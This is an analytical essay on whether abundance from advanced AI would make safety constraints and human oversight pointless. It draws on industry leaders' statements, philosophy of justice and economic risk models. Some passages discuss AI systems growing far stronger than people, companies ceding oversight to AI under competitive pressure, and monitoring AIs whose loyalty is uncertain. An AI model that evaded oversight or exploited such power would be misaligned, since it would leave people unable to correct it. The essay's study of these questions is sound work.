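# Whether abundance from advanced AI removes the need for safety constraints and oversight

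## What the claim says and who makes it

Several technology industry leaders expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI), working through software and robots, to make most goods and services very cheap, a result they call abundance. Legislators, researchers and some of the same leaders want to limit what AI systems may do and ensure that people can still monitor and correct them. The dispute is over whether such limits would still have a purpose once machines supplied nearly everything at almost no cost.

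Abundance means that most goods and services take very little labour and money to produce, though some things may still be scarce. A safety constraint is a limit meant to prevent harm, either on what an AI system may do or on how a company builds, tests or releases it. Oversight is the ability of people or institutions to see what an AI system or its owner does, judge it, and stop or correct it.

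Constraints and oversight take money, computing power or time, or reduce performance. Researchers call this the safety tax or alignment tax, where "alignment" means making an AI system behave as people intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted such a tradeoff in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore mostly sacrificed its position relative to rivals, and cheaper goods would not obviously make that sacrifice easier.

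### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version, the pointlessness claim, is that constraints become pointless once everything is plentiful. The delay claim is that constraints may do some good, but the gains from AI are so large that postponing them does more harm than the constraints prevent. The affordability claim is that a rich world can easily pay for safety and has less to fight over, so its constraints can be lighter.

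The pointlessness claim depends on how closely AI safety rules resemble rationing, a comparison called the resource-limit analogy. A government rations petrol when there is too little of it and stops when supplies recover. If safety rules resemble rationing, they too should end when scarcity ends.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has repeatedly predicted the abundance that the claim assumes. In January 2026 he said on a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AI and robots "will saturate all human desire" (ABP Live, *Universal High Income, Free Goods*). In September he told a Chinese state broadcaster that "it's not clear to me that money will even matter in the future" (Fore, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, 2026). Days later, at the White House, he called an "age of abundance" by far the most likely outcome (Kanchwala, *'Most Likely Outcome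 Is An Age Of Abundance'*, 2026). He has also told an investors' conference that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could build anyone a castle as a "side project" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*).

Musk draws conclusions from all this about money and work. He wrote that saving for the distant future is "pointless", in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'*. He also says that jobs will be optional and that governments should send everyone cheques. He does not say in any of these remarks that AI should therefore go without limits. There is reason to discount his forecasts a little, since Fore notes that he has kept pushing back the date and that his Tesla pay package includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots.

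Musk asserts the premise of the pointlessness claim but not its conclusion, which is harder to attribute. The best evidence that people hold something like it is indirect. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and expressly not a statement of company policy, describes an outlook common in the industry: people will give up their leading place in the economy to machines, and may or may not grow rich in the process. The essay says that "when it is articulated at all, it is usually in whispers." This is one person's testimony about what others think, and it gives a different reason for abandoning oversight. The essay imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, so that human managers only slow it down. Competition then pushes the managers to give up oversight because it holds the company back,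 which is nearly the opposite of giving it up because it has become pointless. It seems fairer to treat the pointlessness claim as an inference a listener might draw from talk of limitless plenty than to attribute it to anyone by name.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argues that medicine is primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could therefore prevent many common deaths, from car crashes to pandemics. In his view, anyone who holds the technology back is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value, so the public would bear almost all of the loss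 from delay. He offers nuclear power as a precedent. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 plants by the year 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back a technology until its safety is clear.

In the manifesto, Andreessen does not estimate how many people would die because of a month's delay, or how many a serious failure of AI might kill, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since tried to calculate how much risk the gains would justify. Without such an estimate, the claim about delay shows only that constraints have drawbacks, which hardly anyone denies. Amodei himself grants that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation.

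Andreessen doesn't think that scarcity will end either. He measures abundance by falling prices and hopes to see all physical goods become "as cheap as pencils", but he also holds, after Milton Friedman, that human wants are infinite. If they are, people will always want something they cannot have, and the condition under which constraints lapse, according to the pointlessness claim, will never be met. His argument doesn't depend on that condition, because he objects to the harm he thinks constraints do now. His firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reissued a podcast episode about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

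The affordability claim appears in parts, and Andreessen again provides several. He writes that markets create the wealth that "pays for everything else we want as a society", and he names basic research, welfare programmes and national defence. He also writes that stagnation leads to "zero-sum thinking" and internal fighting, while commerce diverts people who might otherwise raise armies. A reader could combine these points into an argument that a growing world can pay for AI safety and will be calmer, but Andreessen does not, and his list of enemy slogans also includes "trust and safety" and "risk management". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said at the White House meeting that there is "no conflict" between innovation and safety. That is compatible with the affordability claim, though Kanchwala reports no argument for it.

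Musk himself disputes the part about peace. On the January podcast, he suggested that plenty might bring social unrest once people's material needs were fully met, ABP Live reports. The claim also goes from "safety is affordable" to "constraints can be lighter" without showing that wealth reduces the danger. Without that premise, lighter constraints don't follow, because people commonly buy more of something useful when it becomes cheaper.

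### Leaders who expect abundance and ask for limits

Amodei has written about the coming benefits of AI at greater length than most enthusiasts, and he also wants binding rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. On this view, abundance depends on safety, so the prospect of abundance can't justify dropping safety along the way.

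Amodei called for stricter regulation over the course of 2026. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked only for "limited rules", because government action can destroy economic value, coerces people who doubt the risks and may be right, and often backfires. He wanted stronger evidence before supporting stronger measures. By June he thought that evidence had arrived, mainly from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "more serious and binding regulation" modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit their most advanced models to technical testing and audit, and the authorities could block or reverse a release.

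In late November he set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers must assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or licensed third parties must test and audit models, with power to stop training, internal use or release.
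- Independent evaluators must have access to the companies close to that of an employee.
- A much more capable model must wait about 60 to 90 days before its developer may use it to improve the next generation.
- Security and safety standards must rise with a model's abilities.

In a passage that Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei still rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He therefore shares the delay claim's premise that the benefits are a reason not to stop, but he does not treat them as a reason to avoid testing, audits or a slower pace. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks even this position is too lax. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's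 lead over China, so he thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, moved in the same direction on the same day as Amodei. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding for people to control. This bears directly on the claim that abundance makes safety constraints pointless, because the argument holds even if everything goes well. The proposal would relax the limits as confidence in safety techniques increases and human abilities grow, but it does not include wealth among the conditions. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration,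 but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full.

The proposal gives few details, as Altman concedes. OpenAI favours measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It is far from clear that this score tracks what makes a system hard to control. Still, Altman, whose company profits from more capable models, has said that he would cap their capability for reasons unrelated to shortage.

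Growth enthusiasts are also divided. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, addresses its readers as friends of abundance and presents a "case for keeping calm" about regulation. It also cites a Carnegie Endowment scholar's advice that the pro-technology side should accept guardrails now, before a panic produces worse ones.

### How far abundance has come by late 2026

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen steeply in recent years. Estimates of what it costs to complete a whole task with AI differ, and the economy is nowhere near the abundance Musk describes. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Kanchwala cites, expects AI to enlarge the economy by only about 1 per cent by 2035.

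In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that cheap, capable AI need not quickly produce abundance. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Models have improved a great deal since the paper was published, so its forecast now depends more on adoption staying slow, but this progress does not refute the argument, which concerns the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to treat AI as a potential superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually conceive it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without "drastic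 policy interventions". They predict that as machines take over more work, controlling AI will make up a growing share of what people do in their jobs.

A falling price is in any case weaker evidence of abundance than it looks. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with three things to spend on: goods that machines produce (quantity X, price q), a good in fixed supply such as land (quantity S, price p), and everything else. Let M be the economy's stock of ordinary resources, and let β and γ be the weights people give to land and to everything else. In equilibrium

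pS = (β/γ)(M − qX).

The rent on land depends on what people have left after paying for machine-made goods. Song counts those goods as abundant only when total spending on them, qX, falls towards zero. Suppose M is 100, the two weights are equal, and people spend 60 on machine-made goods, so the rent on land is 40. The price of machine-made goods then falls to a tenth. If people buy five times as much, their spending drops to 30 and the rent rises to 70. If they buy fifteen times as much, spending rises to 90 and the rent falls to 10, but machine-made goods then absorb nearly all the economy's resources, so it would be odd to call them abundant.

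Song lists land, energy connections, specialised computing capacity and human attention as things whose supply stays fixed or adjusts slowly. Computing is the least settled case. In the simulations, income from owning a fixed stock of computing capacity falls almost to zero when better technology makes the stock go further, but rises when capacity puts a hard ceiling on output. These numbers are synthetic and come from a model with competitive markets. Song used AI tools extensively and says the proofs still need a final human check, but the equation above follows in a few lines from the budget constraint and the assumed preferences.

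Musk ran into the same difficulty in April 2026, when an X user asked him who would get the penthouse if money meant nothing. He replied that everyone could have one, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. Robots could perhaps build that many towers, but they could not put them all on the same street.

### Rationing rules, harm rules and accountability rules

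Abundance would end some kinds of scarcity but not others, so its effect on a rule depends on why the rule exists. Rationing rules exist because something is in short supply. A hosepipe ban ends with the drought, and a chatbot company can lift its daily cap on subscribers' questions once it has enough chips. The resource-limit analogy is sound for rules like these.

Rules against harm exist because some acts can injure others, however plentiful goods are. The law against drunk driving became more necessary when cars became cheap, because there were more of them on the road. Similarly, a rule that an AI model must not help anyone make a biological weapon would become more urgent if laboratory equipment were cheap.

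Accountability rules let people check and remove those who hold power over them. Voters can dismiss a mayor, and an auditor can inspect the town's accounts whether the town is rich or poor. A requirement that AI developers admit independent evaluators to their offices is one such rule.

None of Amodei's five principles is a rationing rule. Risk assessments, tests and rising standards are mainly harm rules, while access for evaluators and the duty to disclose incidents serve accountability. The waiting period comes closest to rationing, since it exists partly because people competent to judge a new model have limited time. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which Mynavi News reports is partly meant to give human researchers time to study what a new model is like. Cheap goods don't give these researchers more time, and faster development gives them more to examine. AI systems might one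 day do the examining, which could shorten the wait, but somebody would first have to establish that those systems could be trusted.

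## Philosophical arguments about which rules depend on scarcity

### Hume's world without property

The idea that plenty can make a rule pointless is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining worlds where they would have no use, the best known of which is a world of extreme plenty. The weather is always mild, so nobody needs clothes. Food grows wild, and everyone has, without work or worry, whatever "his most voracious appetites can want". Hume thought that people there would never have invented property. Anyone whose fruit was taken could pick another just as good, so a law against theft would serve no purpose. Musk forecasts almost the same condition from AI and robots.

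Hume also argued that after a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people take what they need to survive and nobody blames them for ignoring ownership. In a world of perfect kindness, nobody would need to hold a neighbour to a promise. An honest man who fell among ruffians would have to look after himself. He concluded that property suits a middle state, in which most goods come only through labour and people care most about themselves and their friends. Hume had already made the point in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, in a part that libertarianism.org reprints as *Justice and Property*. There he wrote that widespread generosity and "the perfect abundance of every thing" would make justice useless.

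He also gave two real examples, air and water. Nobody owns the air, he observed, and nobody can wrong others by "the most lavish use and enjoyment" of either. That was reasonable in 1751. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* uses the same examples but limits the claim to the period before the industrial revolution, when fresh air and clean water raised no questions of fair shares. Factories then made cloth and iron cheap but also filled the air with smoke. Abundant goods thus made clean air scarce, and governments eventually had to make new rules to limit the harm.

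Hume's conclusion is narrower than the word "justice" suggests, because he means rules about property and promises. When he asks, "Why give rise to property, where there cannot possibly be any injury?", the only injury he has in mind is the loss of something replaceable. An enemy can still beat, slander or imprison someone who has plenty. Hume comes close to saying so when he discusses the poets' stories of a golden age. The poets imagined good weather and rivers of wine and milk, but they also removed avarice, ambition and cruelty from the human heart, evidently because they did not expect abundance to do so.

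The abundance Hume imagines comes from nature, and he expressly excludes farming and shipping. AI companies expect machines to supply the abundance they promise. Somebody would own those machines, and a fault in them could injure people. Hume's scenario has no such machines, so his argument gives no reason to drop rules about their ownership or the accidents they cause.

### Disagreement amid plenty

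The American philosopher John Rawls developed Hume's idea in *A Theory of Justice* under the name "circumstances of justice", meaning the conditions that make just rules possible and necessary. As Tebble (2016) explains in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, Rawls kept Hume's condition of moderate scarcity, in which there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but too little to meet every claim, and replaced limited generosity with disagreement. People disagree about what a good life is, so they would make conflicting claims on their institutions even if none of them were selfish. Rawls allowed that technology might overcome scarcity but assumed that "deep and pervasive differences of religious, philosophical, and ethical doctrine remain".

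Tebble illustrates the point with an imaginary land of plenty, Cornucopia. One group's faith requires a certain place of worship. A second group's faith requires a different one and forbids the first, and a third group holds that nobody should build any. The citizens have unlimited stone and labour, but they still need a rule that all of them can live under, because two of the groups object to what the others would build.

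Two other philosophers whom Tebble discusses reach a similar conclusion by considering people's motives. Jonathan Harrison replied to Hume that if people in a world of plenty were sometimes malevolent, society would still need rules to protect them from one another. G. A. Cohen made the same reply to Rawls, adding that spite and disagreement would survive the end of scarcity. Tebble concludes that scarcity explains nothing about why people need justice, which seems too strong. Cornucopia shows that some rules would outlive scarcity, so scarcity can't explain rules in general, but it could still explain particular ones, such as a law against stealing bread.

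Tebble's own view is that people would need rules even if they agreed about everything, because no central body could gather what each of them knows about their aims and how to pursue them. Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than the argument that people need rules because they disagree. A system that talked with everyone daily might collect much of that knowledge, but it could not make the three groups in Cornucopia want the same thing. Disputes over AI are often about what people want. Altman's proposal to cap the intelligence of AI systems rests on the belief that people should stay in charge of their future, and abundance will not persuade someone who would gladly give up that control.

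### Marx and Engels on the end of coercion

Karl Marx applied this idea to wages in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. He expected a society just emerging from capitalism to give each worker a certificate for the hours worked, minus deductions for such things as schools and support for people unable to work. The worker could exchange it for goods that had taken that many hours to make. Marx thought this would be an advance but still unfair, because a strong worker would earn more than a weak one, and a worker with several children would have to support more people with the same goods. He thought society could drop the certificates and give to each according to need only in a "higher phase", when wealth flowed "more abundantly".

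Marx's labour certificate is a rationing rule, and he is surely right that plenty would make it unnecessary. But he lists other changes alongside plenty, including that the division of labour must no longer enslave people and that they must want work for its own sake.

His collaborator Friedrich Engels extended the argument from wages to government in *Anti-Dühring* (1877). He argued that when nearly everyone must work all day to survive, a small class escapes ordinary labour, takes over law, science and the business of the state, and uses the state to repress everyone else. In his view, modern industry can produce enough for everyone, so the division into classes loses its basis. With no class left to repress, the state "dies out", and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things".

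Engels's claim that the state would fade away is the boldest in the older literature about how plenty could affect coercive power, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to free AI companies from oversight. He thought the state would fade only after society had taken possession of the factories, so high output alone was not enough. Under private ownership, he wrote, plenty produces gluts and unemployment, and he quoted the French socialist Charles Fourier's remark that abundance "becomes the source of distress and want". A world in which a few companies own the robots would not meet his condition, however much the robots made. He also conceded that ruling classes keep their position by violence and fraud, which leaves open whether they would give it up once the original reason for it was gone. And he expected the administration of things to continue. Inspecting a reactor or auditing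 an AI model looks more like administration than class rule, and the people who do that work would need to be checked too.

Cohen (1995), in *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, called the Marxist reliance on superabundance a "technological fix" and argued that it had been a way to avoid questions about justice. Roberts, in *Analytical Marxism*, explains that Marxists expected history to bring both a workers' movement and an age of abundance, so they saw no need to work out who should get what, or why. Cohen came to think that the planet could not support such abundance. He rejected what he called Marx's "extravagant, pre-Green, materialist optimism", and without that optimism Marxists had to do the moral philosophy they had put off.

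People who expect AI to deliver clean energy in bulk will dispute Cohen's ecological forecast, and they may be right, but the complaint about avoidance holds either way. A legislature that leaves AI unregulated because it expects abundance will have no rules ready for the intervening years if abundance comes late. Even if it comes on time, the legislature will still have to decide who controls the machines.

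### Hart's five facts

H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, offers a better instrument for sorting rules, because he treats scarcity as one cause among several. Hart, a British legal philosopher, assumed only that people generally want to go on living. He then listed five plain facts that give them reason to have certain rules:

- People are vulnerable. They sometimes attack one another and are easily hurt, so the most important rules restrict violence.
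- People are approximately equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since "even the strongest must sleep at times", and so mutual restraint pays.
- Altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules of restraint, and devils would not keep them.
- Resources are limited. Food, clothes and shelter take work, so growers must be able to keep others off the crop. Because people divide up the work, they also need rules for exchange and promises.
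- Understanding and strength of will are limited. Some people will always prefer a quick gain to their long-term interest, so there must be penalties.

Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. Humans might have been able to draw food from the air, as plants do. One can therefore imagine that one of these facts were not true and see which rules would no longer have a reason.

If food, clothes and shelter became limitless and nothing else changed, the rules that protect crops and stores would disappear, and so would most rules for buying and selling. Some ownership would probably survive for other reasons. A locked front door keeps out burglars, but it also protects people while they sleep and lets them be alone. Hart traces promises both to the division of labour and to a lasting need to cooperate, so they would also survive in part. For example, two AI developers who agree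 to postpone a dangerous experiment exchange no goods, but each must be able to rely on the other.

Abundance would not remove the need for a rule against killing, because people would still be vulnerable to violence. Their altruism would also still be limited. Abundance would remove some motives for crime, and there would probably be fewer robberies if everyone had enough, but jealousy, revenge, ambition and religious hatred do not depend on poverty. The police might have less to do, and that saving supports part of the affordability claim, but society would still need the law they enforce.

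Penalties would still be needed amid abundance for a similar reason. Hart thought most people would cooperate willingly, but that without penalties they would be at the mercy of those who enjoy the benefits of the rules while breaking them. "To obey, without this, would be to risk going to the wall," he wrote. An AI company that delays a model for safety runs this risk if its rivals don't delay theirs, even if consumer goods are cheap.

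Hart's list also implies that an AI system would need no rules of restraint if it were an angel in his sense, never tempted to harm anyone. But people would have to know that it was one, and human understanding is limited. Developers who want to lift a constraint for this reason need evidence about the system's motives and competence, which the state of the economy does not provide.

### When some parties are far stronger than others

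The machines that produce cheap goods might upset the approximate equality of people, although the goods themselves do not. Hart imagined a few men immensely stronger than the others and "better able to dispense with rest", who would gain much by aggression and little by compromise. AI systems do not need rest, and their operators can run many copies of one at once. If such systems became far more capable than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, they would be fairly similar to the men Hart imagined.

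Hart thought that organised penalties work because those who support the law are together stronger than those who break it. If the lawbreakers are stronger, enforcement fails, because trying to punish them is at least as dangerous as leaving them alone, and the weak can only submit "on the best terms they could make". His real-world example was international affairs, where large differences in strength between states had for centuries kept the law out of any question that a powerful state considered vital.

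Hart expected the strong to form rival camps that sometimes fought, and he attributed their rivalry to limited resources. Abundance might therefore reduce fighting among the strong, but on his account it would not free the weak from submission, because their submission results from the difference in strength alone.

Hume had considered the same case from the other side. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought people would owe such creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and the creatures could own nothing securely: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Readers today may well put themselves in the creatures' place. Hume also shows how little protection the duty of gentleness gives. Europeans, he wrote, imagined that they stood in the same position toward the peoples of the Americas,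 and they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. Whether a powerful AI system with ample resources would treat people any better depends on its goals, which is a separate question.

Hume argued that rules lapse when they become useless. When one party is much stronger than the other, the rules become useless only to the stronger party. The weaker party needs them more than ever but can no longer enforce them. If AI systems could become much stronger than people, people therefore have a reason to establish constraints and oversight early, while they can still switch systems off and refuse to build the next one.

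One can object that people need not face powerful AI systems alone. Hart's condition concerns the combined strength of the law's supporters, who could include other AI systems that might watch for misconduct and help stop it. This could preserve something like equality, but the rule of law would then depend on the loyalty of the monitoring systems, so people would need to constrain and check them with particular care.

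### Five limits and what they limit

The resource-limit analogy has to hold for each rule separately, because the word "limit" covers very different rules. Five familiar examples show how much abundance would loosen each one.

Water rationing fits the analogy completely. Fresh water runs short in particular places at particular times. If AI helped make energy very cheap, a coastal city could desalinate as much seawater as it needed and stop rationing, but it would still keep its law against poisoning the reservoir. Hume described the reverse case, in countries where people owned the water but not the land because wells were few and land was plentiful.

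Fishing quotas fit less well, because the shortage lies in how fast fish breed. In the standard textbook model, a stock of X tonnes in waters that can support K tonnes grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K),

where r is the growth rate of a small stock. Growth is greatest when the stock is half of K, and it then equals rK/4. If K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the sea can replace at most 10,000 tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 12,000 tonnes every year will destroy the stock, however large it was at the start. Robot trawlers would make fishing cheaper and so make the quota more necessary. AI might instead help farms or laboratories to produce fish so cheaply that few people bothered with the wild kind, and the quota would then cease to matter. The outcome depends on which becomes cheap first, the catching or the substitute.

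Speed limits exist because the body's ability to survive a collision and the driver's time to react are in short supply, not because speed is. Any modern car can go faster than the limits allow. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 40 miles per hour carries nearly 80 per cent more energy than the same car at 30. Making cars cheaper would not change this. Better automatic driving could, and a government might then reasonably raise the limit because crashes had become rarer or milder.

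In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. Congress abolished it in 1995, long after the embargo had ended, but the states kept setting their own limits, most of them higher. The country still needed speed limits to prevent deaths after it no longer needed one to save fuel.

Drug approval is limited by the number of reviewers and by the need to find out what a drug does to people before many of them take it, which is the main purpose of approval. Patients can die while a good medicine waits for review, so Andreessen's complaint about the harm caused by delay has real force here, and AI could shorten the wait. But AI could also produce many more candidate drugs, which would leave regulators with more to find out. It might also make testing much cheaper, for instance by predicting side effects accurately enough to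 replace some trials. Regulators could then accept a different kind of proof, but they would have no reason to approve drugs without any.

Unlike rules that respond to scarcity, the rules for handling dangerous pathogens create it on purpose. Governments have confined the known stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. If AI and cheap equipment let any competent student make such a virus, it would no longer be scarce, which is the danger the rules are meant to prevent.

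Many rules for AI set thresholds based on a resource without rationing it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Legislators chose this figure as a rough indicator of what a model can do, not as a limit on computing power. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed the threshold. It may need to change as the relationship between computing power and ability shifts, but an abundance of chips would not remove the reason for having one.

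### Goods that cannot be multiplied

Some goods would stay scarce even if machines could make anything. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods, because their value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's, or on how few people use them. Only one runner can win a race, and a quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone can afford to go there. Hirsch argued that as people get more ordinary goods, they compete harder for positional ones, so growth can make this scarcity worse. Musk's promise of a penthouse for everyone has the same problem.

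Societies allocate positional goods by auction, lottery, queue, examination or planning permission. These rules ration scarce goods, but abundance would not end them. The resource-limit analogy therefore fails even for some rules that exist because of scarcity.

People can soften the competition by creating more positions to compete for. A town with forty clubs has forty presidents, and AI could supply endless games, each with its own champion. This may well satisfy a desire for status, but it works less well when the position brings power over others. However cheap goods become, two companies cannot both be first to build a decisive AI system, and two rival states cannot both have military superiority.

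### Whether plenty would make people harder to hurt

The best reply in defence of abundance is consistent with nearly all of these points: abundance could make people less vulnerable. A rich society can buy protection as well as food. It could filter the air in every building, produce a vaccine within days of an outbreak and fix software flaws before criminals find them. Hart points out that some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If people became equally hard to hurt, he wrote, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would vanish. By the same reasoning, better medicine and defences could weaken the case for some constraints on AI.

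The reply is sound as far as it goes, and societies already act on it when they relax quarantine for a disease that vaccination has made mild. But plenty also affects attackers. The expected harm in a year is roughly

H = n × s × D,

where n is the number of attempts, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage when one does. Wealth spent on defence lowers s and D. Cheap laboratories and capable AI assistants raise n, and may raise s as well. Suppose that better vaccines cut the deaths from each release of a pathogen by nine-tenths, while cheap equipment makes releases twenty times as frequent. Expected deaths then double, and the rules on pathogens deserve to be stricter than before. With releases only five times as frequent, expected deaths would halve, and a government could consider relaxing them. Nothing in the idea of abundance settles which of these will happen.

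Defences also have to reach people before the danger does. Smallpox vaccine has existed for more than two centuries, but most people born since routine vaccination ended have never had it. A large stockpile of vaccine would therefore not make it safe to send the virus to every university. If the possible harm is irreversible, such as human extinction, a government could not learn whether a safety rule is still needed by relaxing it and watching what happens.

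The reply is weakest where the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. Hart had in mind people who could no longer injure each other. If AI systems design the vaccines, run the power stations and repair the software, people may be well protected from one another but wholly exposed to a failure or hostile act by those systems. More protection of this kind makes people more dependent on the systems, which strengthens the reason to test them and keep the ability to replace them. Physical protection also would not keep officials honest or let citizens remove them, so rules of accountability would keep most of their purpose even if nobody could be physically hurt.

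## Economic models of growth and catastrophic risk

Hart's list can help sort rules by purpose, but a government can't use it to decide how much danger to accept in return for abundance. A few economists have tried to calculate this by putting the gains from AI and the risk of human extinction into one equation and working out what a society that weighed both would choose. Their answers depend mostly on how much a well-off person gains from becoming richer, and on whether AI would also lengthen people's lives.

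### When growth stops being worth the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While society uses it, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a hazard rate δ, the probability per year that it ends. If society uses the AI for T years and then stops, survivors each consume c₀e^(gT) from then on, where c₀ is consumption per person today. The chance that anyone survives is e^(−δT).

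Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year with consumption c, counting death as zero, and let u′(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but has a probability δ of destroying something worth v(c). Society should therefore continue until v(c) reaches g/δ, the point at which the expected loss, δv(c), equals the gain, g.

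Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption, so v is 6 today. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent, though he calls his hazard figures "completely made up". With these numbers g/δ is 10, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

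How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the gain from extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With log utility, v(c) equals 6 + ln c, where today's consumption is 1. For v to rise from 6 to 10, ln c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to 33 per cent. A society with these preferences should accept that risk to become 55 times as rich.

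With γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level. Society should stop after four and a half years, after facing a total risk of about 4 per cent.

The result is also very sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Nobody can currently tell whether the hazard is 1 or 2 per cent, so the model can't show whether to proceed.

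It does show how wealth changes the tradeoff. Suppose people safely become ten times as rich as they are today. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth 69 years of consumption. A technology that offered 10 per cent growth would be worth using only if its hazard rate were below 0.14 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent today. Jones likewise concludes that people now living in the poorest countries have more reason to gamble on AI than the rich, who have less to gain and more to lose. By this reasoning, abundance is a reason for tighter limits on any dangerous technology that remains.

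### Infinite consumption and longer lives

An enthusiast could reply that 10 per cent growth is far too modest. Jones therefore considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. The risk is now a single gamble at the moment of adoption, and society compares it with a future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. For γ above 1, the greatest risk worth taking is

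δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R),

where g₀ is growth without AI. R, which is 2 per cent in his example, is the rate at which future wellbeing loses weight because of impatience and mortality, after allowing for births.

With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7. A person's wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much they consume, so moving from today's consumption to infinite consumption would justify at most a 1/7 chance of losing everything. The second factor is 1/2, because ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to that ceiling anyway. The product is 1/14, or about 7 per cent. With γ = 3, the product falls to 2.6 per cent.

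These results bear on Musk's prediction that AI and robots will saturate all human desire. If desire can be saturated, wellbeing has a ceiling, and reaching it justifies only a limited risk. Assuming that wellbeing rises without limit, as it does when γ is 1 or less, avoids this conclusion but implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt the assumption when the stakes are this large.

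Jones also finds an important exception that favours faster AI development. If AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to between 25 and 30 per cent, even with γ at 2 or 3. This is because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. For people whose wellbeing more consumption cannot raise, the longer life alone would justify a risk of 25 per cent.

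| γ | Consumption when society should stop (today = 1) | Total risk by then | Greatest one-off risk worth taking for infinite consumption | The same, if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 33% | 93% | 95% |
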